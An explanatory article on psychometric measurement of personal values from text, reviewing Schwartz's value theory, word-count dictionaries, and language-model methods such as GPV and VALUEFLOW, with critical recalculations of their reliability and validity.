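# Measuring values in people and language models from free-form text

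## What is a personal value, and how was it measured before language models?

A personal value is a broad goal that guides a person's life, such as security, achievement or the welfare of others. Psychologists have long measured values with questionnaires, because values help to explain people's opinions, votes and choices. Some people are dead, unwilling to answer or too numerous to survey, so researchers have also tried to infer values from what people write. The latest attempts use large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to interpret and produce language, to read the writing. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), in which a language model picks out statements that show what a writer cares about and scores them against a list of values.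 The paper applies GPV to bloggers and then to language models, which can be measured this way because they also produce text.

Psychometrics is the science of psychological measurement. The term "generative psychometrics" also refers to a different practice, in which language models write questionnaire items and help remove redundant ones. Silveira, Morais and colleagues (2026) describe its main procedure, AI-GENIE, in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics*. They used it to reduce a set of 284 listening-test questions to 57, and did not measure anyone's values.

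### Values, attitudes and traits

Most of this research takes its definition of a value from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), the chapter that proposed a values scale for the European Social Survey, lists six features of values. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, they concern desirable goals, and they hold across situations. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Each person also ranks them by importance, and this ranking guides their actions.

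An attitude is narrower than a value because it concerns a particular object, action or situation. Approval of a tax, for example, is an attitude that may reflect a concern for equality, which is a value. Inferring values from attitudes, such as the opinions in a blog post, is risky, and Schwartz gives two examples. A well-known survey measure classifies people as "materialists" or "post-materialists" by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with that of creating more jobs, the number of people in each group changed substantially, depending on whether inflation or unemployment was the main concern at the time. In the second example, a respondent who puts freedom of speech first may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

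A personality trait describes what someone is usually like, whether or not they approve of it, while a value describes what they think is worth pursuing. For example, an untidy person can value order. Psychologists disagree about how fundamental the difference is. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues note in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* that one influential theory of personality treats values as adaptations that form when traits interact with an environment, whereas more recent work places values on the same level as traits.

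### Ten values in a circle

A value system is a fixed list of values with stated relations among them. Schwartz's system has ten values, which he derives from three requirements of human existence: people's biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. He includes conformity, for example, because groups cannot last unless their members hold back impulses that would hurt others.

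| Higher-order group | Value | Central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
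| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for society and for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success through competence that others recognise |
| Self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

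The rows follow the order of the value circle, so the last value is also a neighbour of the first. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz uses achievement as an example of both. Seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping others (benevolence), but it fits well with seeking authority over them (power). Tradition and conformity share one wedge of the circle, with tradition on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the opposite values (Schwartz, 2022). The four groups form two opposed pairs: self-transcendence against self-enhancement, and openness to change against conservation.

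This arrangement can be tested. If religiosity, for example, correlates most strongly with tradition and least with hedonism, its correlations with the other eight values should decrease steadily along both sides of the circle from tradition to hedonism. Among more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, those who agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish tended to give low priority to conformity and tradition and high priority to universalism and hedonism. Schwartz reports support for the circular structure in samples from 67 nations.

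The division into ten values is less firm than their circular arrangement. In 18 countries, local researchers added items they thought the list had missed, and the analysis turned up no new value, though Schwartz grants that nobody can definitively test whether the list is complete. He also regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many values as is useful. A later version of the theory has 19 values. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, shows how 17 of them fit within the original ten, while the other two, humility and face, fall on borders between the larger groups.

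### Why priorities matter, and how a questionnaire captures them

Most people regard all ten values as desirable, so a high rating for one of them reveals little on its own. Almost any action also serves some values and works against others, and on Schwartz's account behaviour depends on this trade-off. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Someone who cares a good deal about tradition but even more about pleasure may well stay home, while someone who cares less about tradition but has little interest in pleasure may go.

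Schwartz's older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), has people rate abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives. This assumes that people have already put their values into words and can report them. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), now the usual self-report (a questionnaire on which subjects rate themselves), is less direct. Each item describes a person, and subjects indicate how similar that person is to them. The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, and most people finish the shortest in five minutes or less.

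One item from the 57-item version reads: "It is important to her to take care of people she is close to." It measures the caring side of benevolence. Answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave this version to language models in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2024) and scored it in the usual way. For each of the 19 values, they averaged the answers to its three items, then subtracted the average of all the answers in the same session. This subtraction, called centring, leaves only relative priorities. Someone who answers 6, 5 and 4 to the three items for a value has a raw score of 5. If her answers to the whole questionnaire average 4.2, her centred score is +0.8.

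The example below uses invented figures and, for brevity, only four values. Centred scores stand in brackets.

| Subject | Benevolence | Security | Achievement | Power | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 (+1.0) | 5 (0.0) | 5 (0.0) | 4 (−1.0) | 5.0 |
| Ben | 4 (+1.0) | 3 (0.0) | 3 (0.0) | 2 (−1.0) | 3.0 |
| Carla | 4 (+0.5) | 5 (+1.5) | 3 (−0.5) | 2 (−1.5) | 3.5 |

Ana and Ben answer every question differently but have the same priorities. Ana and Carla both rate security 5, but it is Carla's highest priority and only in the middle of Ana's.

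Ana may really care more about everything than Ben does, but centring removes that difference from their scores. Centring also pushes the correlations between values downwards, because when a subject's scores must add up to zero, a rise in one has to be offset by a fall elsewhere. With ten equally variable scores, the average correlation between them must be −1/9, or about −.11, whatever the subjects are like. A modest negative correlation between two centred values is therefore weak evidence that people experience them as conflicting. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), accordingly specifies centring for some kinds of analysis and not for others.

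### Counting words

Before language models, researchers usually measured values in text by counting words. The Personal Values Dictionary (PVD) of Ponizovskiy and colleagues is the most thorough tool of this kind for Schwartz's ten values. It is based on the assumption that people refer more often to what matters to them, whether favourably or not. For example, "safe" and "dangerous" both count towards security, because someone preoccupied with security should use both words.

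The team gathered candidate words from Schwartz's questionnaires, from an existing map of value terms and their synonyms, and from the 20,000 most common words in a large sample of the web. At least two experts assigned each word to a single value or threw it out, which left 2,570 words. The team then checked whether the words for each value occur together in fiction, personal blogs, political blogs and essays, and kept a word only if it clustered with its value in at least two of the four. The final dictionary has 1,068 words, ranging from 85 for security to 140 for self-direction.

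To score a text on each value, a program calculates the frequency of that value's words and subtracts the combined frequency of all value-related words. The subtraction serves the same purpose as centring, because without it a writer who uses many value-related words would score high on every value.

### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results when the thing it measures has not changed. It takes several forms, and a measure can do well on one and badly on another.

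Internal consistency is how closely the parts of a measure agree with one another, for example whether people who endorse one hedonism item also endorse the rest. The usual coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1, and researchers commonly treat .7 as acceptable. Schwartz reports average alphas across the ten values of .57 for the 21-item PVQ, .64 for the 40-item version and .77 for the 57-item version. The low figure for the shortest version is expected because it has only about two items per value and the values are broad. For example, the power value includes both authority and wealth, but a person may want to be in charge and not care about being rich.

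The PVD's average is much higher, at .94, but a list of about a hundred words per value has a built-in advantage over a handful of questions. Topic may also raise the figure, because a post about a church wedding will contain several religious words whatever its author values.

Retest reliability is agreement between measurements of the same subject at different times. Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared what 1,235 bloggers wrote in 2003 with what the same people wrote in 2004, typically about eight months apart. The raw word counts correlated at .52 on average. After correction for each writer's general use of value words, the average fell to .32, ranging from .16 for power to .63 for tradition. So part of the apparent stability came from how much people use value words in general, not from which values they favour. People's values may also have changed in eight months, but hardly enough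 to explain a correlation of .16.

When people judge which values a text expresses, it matters how well they agree. In *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics*, Demetriou, Kim and colleagues (2024) had American participants rate the values of the speaker in 360 songs, with a median of 27 ratings per song. Reliability exceeded .9 for every value, but this is the reliability of the average over all of a song's raters. By the standard formula, .9 for an average of 27 raters corresponds to about .25 for a single rater (own calculation). For 62 of the songs, raters agreed no more than chance would predict on the rank of any value. One reader's judgement is clearly an unreliable basis for a score, although lyrics are unusually ambiguous.

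### Validity

A measure is valid if it measures what it is meant to. It can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many. Ye and colleagues test GPV for three kinds of validity.

A test has construct validity if its scores really reflect the concept it is named after. Researchers usually check it for Schwartz's values by plotting them so that highly correlated values lie close together, then seeing whether they form the circular order that the theory predicts. With the 57-item PVQ, all ten values formed distinct regions in 80% of the samples Schwartz examined, compared with only 44% for the 40-item version. With the PVD, the two main oppositions appeared in every collection of texts, but in three of the five collections self-enhancement lay closer to conservation than to openness to change, which is not the usual result in surveys.

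Concurrent validity is agreement with another measure of the same thing taken at about the same time, and it was the hardest test for the PVD. Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested it with text from two groups of people who had also completed the SVS. One group had written essays for a study, one about their values and one about what they had done in the past week. The other group was Facebook users, and the text was their status updates. The table gives the correlation between the dictionary's score for each value and the writer's own rating of that value.

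| Value | Essays | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .23 | .11 |
| Stimulation | .12 | .11 |
| Hedonism | .22 | .10 |
| Achievement | .17 | .10 |
| Power | −.02 | −.04 |
| Security | .00 | .02 |
| Conformity | .07 | −.05 |
| Tradition | .31 | .16 |
| Benevolence | .18 | .07 |
| Universalism | .29 | .14 |

The average correlation between word counts and self-ratings is .16 for the essays and .07 for Facebook (own calculation). The highest, .31 for tradition, means that word counts account for only about a tenth of the variation in self-ratings. The two show no detectable agreement for power, security or conformity. People who used power words more often tended instead to rate themselves higher on self-direction (.19 in the essays).

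A second analysis compared each person's whole ranking of the ten values across the two methods. The average correlation was .41 for the essays and .33 for Facebook. Part of this agreement arises because most people rank values in a broadly similar way, so giving everyone the typical ranking would also score well. With the typical ranking taken out, the correlations dropped to .20 and .10. For comparison, Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite a study in which people close to the subject filled in the ranking on the subject's behalf, and the corresponding figure was .66.

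Ponizovskiy and colleagues point out that low correlations, of .1 to .2, are typical between text measures and questionnaires. They propose treating references to values in text as a separate indicator that complements self-report. They may be right, since writing a status update is a different act from rating oneself. But one could defend a poor instrument with the same argument, so the proposal needs evidence that the text scores track something else that values ought to influence.

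Such evidence comes under predictive validity, the extent to which a measure predicts later behaviour or outcomes. For example, security scores from this year's diaries might predict who buys insurance next year. In practice the term often covers weaker tests. Ponizovskiy and colleagues use it for correlations with the writer's gender, age and political side, which are not later outcomes. Women used more benevolence words than men (an average correlation of .23) and fewer power words (−.17), as the team expected from surveys. They also used fewer universalism words (−.10), although women score higher than men on universalism in surveys.

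An earlier study by Boyd and colleagues, which collected the same essays, compared people's values with their reported behaviour. The themes in people's essays about their values explained more of what they wrote about doing in the past week than their SVS scores did. Because each person wrote both essays, shared habits of vocabulary may explain some of that advantage.

### Response bias

A response bias is a pattern in answers caused by how the questions are asked rather than by what the researcher wants to measure. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Every PVQ item describes someone who considers something important, so an acquiescent subject scores high on all ten values. Centring corrects for this fairly well because it removes whatever raises all the answers equally.

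Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. It raises scores for benevolence and lowers scores for power, and centring doesn't remove it because it affects some values more than others. It can also affect text. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspect that it helps to explain why they found no correlation for power, which people may value without wanting to say so, and they expect the pressure to grow with the size of the audience. As evidence, they say that removing the typical ranking weakened the Facebook results much more than the essay results. The published figures only partly support this. The drop was almost the same in absolute terms, .23 for Facebook and .21 for the essays, but it was about 70% of the original Facebook figure and about half of the original essay figure (own calculation).

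## How does a language model turn free text into value scores?

A word count misses any value that a text expresses without using the listed words. Ye and colleagues give the example of a pupil who enjoys a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam. The passage shows a concern for achievement but contains none of the PVD's achievement words. It does contain "money", which the PVD counts towards power, although the pupil only picked some up. GPV uses language models to read the text instead of counting words.

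Ye and colleagues define value measurement as a function, f(V, D) = w. V is a value system, D is what the subject has said, written or done, and w is a list of numbers giving each value's relative importance to the subject. Questionnaires fit this definition, with D as the answers and f as the scoring rule. The PVD also fits, with f as a word count. In GPV, f has four steps. A program cuts the text into chunks, a language model rewrites each chunk as a list of short statements, a second language model judges every statement against every value, and the program averages the judgements.

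### From text to perceptions

In GPV, the short statements are called "perceptions". The name comes from the theory that people's values influence what they notice, which Ye and colleagues trace to a 1948 paper by Leo Postman, Jerome Bruner and Elliott McGinnies. The three psychologists showed people words for fractions of a second and reported that people recognised a word sooner if it related to a value they held. Ye and colleagues give the example of a plan for a new park. Someone who values hedonism will talk about how fun the park could be, and someone who values economic efficiency will talk about the cost.

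GPV works in the opposite direction, inferring what people value from what they mention. This inference is less reliable, because people also mention things for other reasons. A town treasurer will bring up the cost of the park regardless of her values, because costs are her job. The term "perception" also covers much more than noticing. One of the paper's examples is the opinion "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities".

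The program cuts long texts into chunks of about 250 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or somewhat under 200 English words. Ye and colleagues chose a small size because it improves the next step, but the model then processes each chunk without the rest of the post. If a blogger makes an outrageous remark and admits three paragraphs later that she was joking, the remark may still count toward her scores.

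GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then parses each chunk into perceptions. Its instructions require each perception to express a value, describe the author accurately, make sense on its own, and be atomic, meaning it can't be split into smaller statements. Together, the perceptions from a chunk must cover everything in it that bears on the author's values.

The instructions include a model answer, which shows how hard these criteria are to meet. The example text is by someone who is starting a programme to prepare for perpetual religious vows, is happy to see old classmates again, and admires a professor. The model answer has two perceptions, one about being back among classmates and one about the professor's teaching. The first could be split into two statements, and neither perception mentions the vows, which are surely the strongest sign of a value in the passage.

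To check the parsing, Ye and colleagues had four master's and doctoral students with training in psychology examine 20 blog segments and the 88 perceptions that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from them. On average, the students judged that 89.7% of the perceptions expressed a value and described the author accurately, 95.7% were atomic, and 87.8% made sense on their own. They judged the list 93.8% complete, which corresponds to about six missing perceptions (own calculation). Since one perception can fail several criteria, the share that met all of the first three is between 73% and 88% (own calculation).

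These results are good, but the test was small and rather lenient. The students saw the model's output and judged whether it was acceptable. The test would have been harder if they had first written their own lists and then compared them with the model's. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the four students had similar backgrounds and that the blogs rarely covered controversial subjects.

### From perceptions to scores

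The rater in GPV is ValueLlama, a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B that Ye and colleagues trained further for this task. For each pair of a perception and a value, it classifies whether the perception is relevant to the value, and whether it supports the value, opposes it, or could do either depending on context. GPV uses the probability that the model assigns to each answer.

If the probability of "relevant" is 0.5 or less, the value counts as unmeasured for that perception. It also counts as unmeasured if the answer to the second question is "either". In all other cases the score is

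score = p(support) − p(oppose),

which lies between −1 and +1. The subject's score for a value is the plain average over all the perceptions that yielded a score for it. Unmeasured pairs don't enter the average, not even as zeros.

The text and figures in this example are invented. Dora, a nurse, blogs about her week. After a night shift she drove to her mother's house to put up a handrail. Her supervisor wants her to apply to be ward manager, and the money would help, but she would hate telling colleagues what to do. She has also booked a flight to Lisbon, with no plan and no hotel, and can't wait. The parser extracts four perceptions, and the table shows only the pairs that reach the relevance threshold.

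| Perception | Value | p(relevant) | p(support) | p(oppose) | p(either) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to her mother's after a night shift to put up a handrail | Benevolence | .98 | .97 | .01 | .02 | +.96 |
| Same | Security | .71 | .80 | .04 | .16 | +.76 |
| Hating the idea of telling colleagues what to do | Power | .95 | .04 | .90 | .06 | −.86 |
| Considering promotion because the money would help | Power | .62 | .55 | .15 | .30 | +.40 |
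| Same | Security | .58 | .38 | .10 | .52 | unmeasured |
| Same | Achievement | .41 | – | – | – | unmeasured |
| Looking forward to Lisbon with no plan and no hotel | Stimulation | .99 | .98 | .01 | .01 | +.97 |
| Same | Security | .66 | .06 | .80 | .14 | −.74 |

Dora's scores are +.97 for stimulation, +.96 for benevolence, +.01 for security and −.23 for power. She has no score for the other six of Schwartz's values. Her security score is close to zero because two clear judgements cancel out. A subject who was lukewarm about security in every remark would get the same score.

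The formula measures how certain the rater is, not how much the subject cares. The +.40 for promotion means that the rater wasn't sure how to read the sentence, not that Dora has a mild interest in money. Suppose that Dora had instead given up her job to nurse her mother for two years. The rater was already almost certain that the handrail supported benevolence, so her benevolence score would stay at about +.96.

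Published scores cluster near the top of the scale as a result. When Ye and colleagues applied GPV to 17 language models, all of them scored between .87 and 1.00 on benevolence. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on spirituality and .85 on concern for others. A score of 1.00 means only that every scored statement was favourable and that the rater had almost no doubt about any of them, so it would be odd to conclude that spirituality matters more to the model.

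The average also ignores how often a value comes up. Suppose Dora keeps blogging until she has 50 perceptions about helping her family and friends. In 45 of them she helps, which scores +.96 each time, and in five she is too tired and stays at home, which scores −.80 each time. Her benevolence score is now (45 × .96 − 5 × .80) / 50 = +.78. Her stimulation score is still +.97 from the single trip to Lisbon, so GPV ranks a value that came up once above one that came up 50 times.

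This can easily happen with real data. Ye and colleagues obtained 48,888 scored pairs of a perception and a value from 791 blogs. On average, each blog yielded about 13 pairs for stimulation but fewer than two for benevolence (own calculation). A score averaged over two statements is unreliable, but GPV treats it the same as one averaged over 13.

It can make sense to ignore how often a value comes up. A nurse writes about caring for people partly because she does it all day, and the PVD, which relies on frequency, can't separate a person's values from their usual topics. But Ye and colleagues define w as the relative importance of each value, and their formula doesn't compare one value with another. The scores are closer to a measure of how consistently and clearly someone speaks in favour of a value when it comes up.

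### How accurate is ValueLlama?

ValueLlama was trained on two datasets, ValueBench and ValuePrism. ValueBench, which is also used to test language models, has about two thousand items from 44 psychological questionnaires, covering 453 values and related concepts. Each item counts as relevant to the value it measures in its questionnaire. Ye and colleagues paired items with values at random to create examples of irrelevance. ValuePrism links everyday situations written by people to values proposed by a language model. A language model also supplied the relevance and valence labels, and human annotators checked their quality.

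To test the result, Ye and colleagues held back 50 values and 200 items belonging to them, and made sure none of these values occurred in ValuePrism either. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4 Turbo and to Kaleido, an earlier model built to identify and assess values in text.

| Rater | Relevance correct | Valence correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.8% | 87.5% |
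| ValueLlama | 90.0% | 91.5% |

Of the 200 items used to test valence, 146 support their value and 54 oppose it, so a rater that always answered "support" would be right 73% of the time. ValueLlama does much better, with 17 errors instead of 54. It got eight more items right than GPT-4 Turbo, a difference that may be due to chance (own calculations). The paper gives no separate accuracy for the 54 opposing items. If all 17 errors were among them, ValueLlama would have recognised only 69% of the opposing items (own calculation).

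The relevance figure of 79.8% is harder to interpret. All 200 items belong to their value, so a rater that always answered "yes" would score 100% if the test contained nothing else. The team may have added irrelevant pairs, as it did in training. No number of correct answers out of 200 comes to 79.8%, but 319 out of 400 does (own calculation). Random pairs are easy to reject, because an item about keeping one's desk tidy, for example, has nothing to do with spirituality. It is harder to decide whether a remark in a blog about locking the door concerns security, conformity or neither.

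*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports that ValueLlama approximates psychologists' judgments with about 90% accuracy. These judgments are the scoring keys of questionnaires, not scores that psychologists gave to bloggers after reading their posts. Questionnaire items are also easier to judge than blog text because they are written to express one value clearly, which a phrase like "Considering promotion because the money would help" does not do.

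ValueLlama had a further advantage in this test because it had been trained on other items from the same 44 questionnaires, which resembled the test items in style. The test items were held back from this extra training, but Llama-3 may already have learned from them in its earlier training, which would also have helped ValueLlama. *Value Portrait* (2025), a study of how to assess language models' values, cites earlier research suggesting that language models' training data probably include the common questionnaires.

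### A trained rater or a prompted one?

Ye and colleagues present ValueLlama as a practical choice because it is small and openly available, which makes large studies affordable. They concede that a more powerful general model with better instructions might do as well. They compared ValueLlama with GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2023, so their results don't show how it compares with current models.

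Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied the general question in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, comparing ways of scoring political texts on three qualities that come in degrees: fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. For all three, people had already compared thousands of pairs of texts and picked the one that showed more of the quality.

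When Licht and colleagues asked general models for a score from 1 to 9, the answers bunched around a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Different models agreed moderately at best, even when they came from the same developer. Smaller models that they trained on as few as 1,000 human comparisons matched or beat general models, including some a hundred times larger. None of the three qualities is a value, but the result supports the decision to train a small rater. It also suggests training the rater on human judgements of the kind of text it will score, which was not done for ValueLlama.

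GPV is still in use. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, use it to check whether simulated people's values vary as much as those of 15,571 real users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit. About four-fifths of the data set's 1.1 million entries (own calculation) are Foursquare records of people's movements, which are very different from the self-expressive writing that GPV was built for. The study also shares authors with the original GPV paper, so its use of GPV isn't an independent endorsement.

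Zhang and colleagues are wary of using language models as judges. A judge trained on much the same text as the model it assesses may accept a stereotype as a good portrayal, such as an absurdly aggressive reply from an "irritable" character. They therefore trained a separate model on records of human behaviour to choose actions in their simulation. The same worry applies to GPV's parser and rater, which are also language models.

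*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes a generation-probability profile, which doesn't need a text rater. It derives value scores from the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made responses, five for each query. A response was tagged with a value only if the two had a correlation of at least .30 in a study of 681 people. Tagging responses this way answers *Value Portrait*'s objection that the labels in most of the field's data sets, including ValueBench and ValuePrism, reflect what a human or machine annotator perceives in a text and so inherit the annotator's stereotypes.

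A correlation of .30 is modest, however, and accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's ratings of a response (own calculation). The method also needs access to a model's probabilities, so it can't measure a blogger's values.

### A fixed list of values or an open one?

Ye and colleagues call GPV "open-vocabulary" because the rater accepts the name of any value, but a researcher still has to supply the list. If the list is Schwartz's ten values, the rater gives at most ten scores, and none is specifically for honesty, however much a blogger writes about it.

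The instructions to ValueLlama include the value's name but no definition. This matters for values whose technical meaning differs from the everyday one. For example, universalism in Schwartz's system includes protecting nature, which most people wouldn't guess from the word. ValueLlama may have learned Schwartz's meaning in training, but it isn't instructed to use it. Adding a definition would be simple, and some later systems include one.

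The Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach (GPLA), from the later paper by Ye and colleagues, instead builds the list of values from the texts. It runs GPV's parser, then uses Kaleido to generate the values behind each perception. A filter removes near-duplicates, keeping the more common name, and GPV scores the subjects on the remaining values. In an earlier evaluation of Kaleido, all three annotators approved 91% of the values it generated, and values were missing in only 0.35% of cases.

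An open list of values can include concerns that Schwartz's theory leaves out, but it lacks the theory's predictions about which values conflict. Researchers can use those predictions to check scores based on Schwartz's list. With a new list, they have to work out how the values relate from the same kind of scores they want to check.

### Averages or intensity scores?

The most direct attempt to measure how strongly a text supports a value is *VALUEFLOW*, a system that Kim, Hyeon and colleagues presented in 2026. It compares texts with one another instead of rating each on its own, because language models disagree about how many points a text deserves but agree much more about which of two texts supports a value more strongly.

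The system first needs a reference collection. For each of 32 values, rights and duties, Kim and colleagues gathered up to 10,000 short texts. Five language models compared the texts two at a time, with the definition of the value in front of them, until each text had been through about 30 rounds. A statistical model then turned the wins and losses into scores. If texts i and j have scores z(i) and z(j), the probability that i beats j is

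P(i beats j) = e^z(i) / (e^z(i) + e^z(j)).

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% with a lead of one point. The program chooses the scores that make the observed results most likely and rescales them to run from −10 to +10. Seven models look for implausible scores, and people correct the ones that at least two models flag.

To score a new text, the system uses another model, Gemma-3-27B, to rank it by intensity alongside five reference texts of widely varying intensity. It does this three times with different reference texts. If the new text consistently ranks just below texts at +8 and just above texts at +4, its score falls between those values. Kim and colleagues chose Gemma-3-27B because its rankings were the least biased by a text's position in the list.

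The comparison of ranking with direct ratings on the same scale used 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. The human labels in the last two rows come from ValueNet, an existing data set.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which models disagree about support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest model | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
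| Average change when the instructions are reworded | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which text is more supportive | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking does better on every measure, but the rows in points probably overstate its lead. The rescaling puts the most extreme text at 10 and leaves most others nearer the middle, so any two models will tend to be fewer points apart. The gain is smaller in the percentages, which don't depend on the spread of the scores in this way. Even with ranking, models' scores differ in direction for more than a quarter of the texts. In a separate study with 25 human evaluators, the reference scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 for the best single model that gave direct ratings.

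A remedy that takes less computation may work as well. Licht and colleagues also found that comparing pairs works better than simply asking for a score. But they did at least as well by asking for a score and averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model that gives 60% to a score of 6, 30% to 7 and 10% to 8 yields 6.5 instead of 6. Kim and colleagues compared their rankings only with plain ratings, so their results don't show that ranking beats this method.

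GPV's formula is the same calculation on a three-point scale, with "support" worth +1, "either" worth 0 and "oppose" worth −1. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average can reflect strength because the answers differ in strength. None of GPV's three answers means "strongly", so an average that falls between their values reflects only the rater's uncertainty. Licht and colleagues warn that language models, especially larger ones, tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer, in which case averaging changes little. This applies to both scales and would help to explain why so many GPV scores lie close to +1 or −1.

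VALUEFLOW also treats irrelevant texts differently from GPV, which leaves them out. VALUEFLOW's instructions for building the reference collection place an unrelated text above one that opposes the value, so it should end up somewhere in the middle of the scale. When Kim and colleagues build a profile of a group from its survey answers, they multiply each answer's intensity by its relevance to the value and average over the questions. A value that rarely comes up therefore gets a score near zero. If relevance is simplified to either 0 or 1, Dora's one trip at +9 among 50 texts would give stimulation +0.18, while 50 acts of kindness at +6 would give benevolence +6, so benevolence would rank above stimulation, the reverse of the GPV example.

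Intensity scores take more work to produce, since each response needs three rankings of six texts for every value. They also describe the text rather than its author. For example, the benevolence reference text "Rescuing people from concentration camps" scores +8.5, mostly because of the act it describes, but a person who writes about such a rescue may be a historian. Kim and colleagues also caution that each value has its own scale. A +5 for benevolence isn't equivalent to a +5 for power, so a researcher can't tell which value matters more to someone just by comparing the scores.

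## How stable are scores taken from free text?

Dora's score of +.97 for stimulation came from one remark about a trip to Lisbon. If her next month of blogging gave −.40, the first score reflected the trip more than her values. A measure of personal values should give similar results for different samples of one person's writing. It should also rank people consistently, so that someone who scores higher than others in one sample tends to do so in the next. Ye and colleagues report a stability figure for GPV that is relevant to the first requirement but hardly to the second.

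Ye and colleagues check whether the score for each pair of a perception and a value has the same sign as the subject's overall score for that value. In the longer version of Dora's blog, her overall benevolence score was positive, so a remark about helping her family counts as a match and a remark about being too tired to help counts as a mismatch. The signs match in 86.6% of the 48,888 pairs from bloggers and in 86.8% of the 19,910 pairs from language models. Ye and colleagues describe both results as desirable stability.

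### What guessing would achieve

Ye and colleagues point out that perceptions support most values more often than they oppose them, because people regard most values as desirable. Someone who had never read a particular blog could therefore guess the signs fairly well by always picking the more common sign for each value.

Self-direction, for example, has 9,044 scored pairs from the bloggers, of which 8,128 support the value and 916 oppose it. Always guessing "support" is therefore right 89.9% of the time. Guessing from each blogger's own overall score is right 8,135 times, which is only seven more and still rounds to 89.9%. The two methods give the same answer for nearly every pair because only 27 pairs came from bloggers with a negative overall score.

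The next table repeats the calculation for all ten values. The counts in the last three columns are own calculations from the published table.

| Value | Pairs | Commoner sign | Matches from guessing | Matches with blogger's own score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 2,636 | Support | 2,204 | 2,290 | 86 |
| Benevolence | 1,492 | Support | 1,306 | 1,354 | 48 |
| Conformity | 5,111 | Oppose | 3,706 | 3,903 | 197 |
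| Tradition | 3,596 | Support | 2,342 | 2,722 | 380 |
| Security | 3,442 | Support | 2,624 | 2,761 | 137 |
| Power | 2,090 | Support | 1,736 | 1,860 | 124 |
| Achievement | 7,696 | Support | 6,889 | 6,916 | 27 |
| Hedonism | 3,599 | Support | 3,172 | 3,205 | 33 |
| Stimulation | 10,182 | Support | 9,191 | 9,205 | 14 |
| Self-direction | 9,044 | Support | 8,128 | 8,135 | 7 |
| All | 48,888 | | 41,298 (84.5%) | 42,351 (86.6%) | 1,053 |

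Guessing reaches 84.5%, so the blogger's own score adds about two percentage points. The gain is even smaller for language models. Guessing is right for 17,226 of the 19,910 pairs (86.5%), and the model's own score is right for 17,279, which is 53 more (own calculation). On seven of the ten values, all 17 models have overall scores with the same sign, so guessing and the model's own score always give the same answer. The 53 extra pairs all come from the other three values, which are tradition, hedonism and power.

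Even the two points for bloggers are an overestimate, because the overall score is an average that includes the perception it is supposed to predict. If a blogger mentions a value only once, that mention always matches her average. If she mentions it twice with opposite signs, the average takes the sign of the stronger score, so one of the two matches. Two remarks with signs set by coin flips would therefore match their average 75% of the time.

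Tradition has by far the largest difference in the table, and even there much of it could arise in this way. The blogs average about 4.5 pairs each for tradition. Suppose every blog had four or five, and every blogger had the same 65% chance of speaking in favour of tradition each time. Even with no difference between the bloggers, their own averages would match about 72% of their remarks (own calculation), compared with 65% for guessing and 76% in the real data. The real blogs vary in how many pairs they have, so this is only a rough guide. Leaving each perception out of the average it is tested against would remove the problem.

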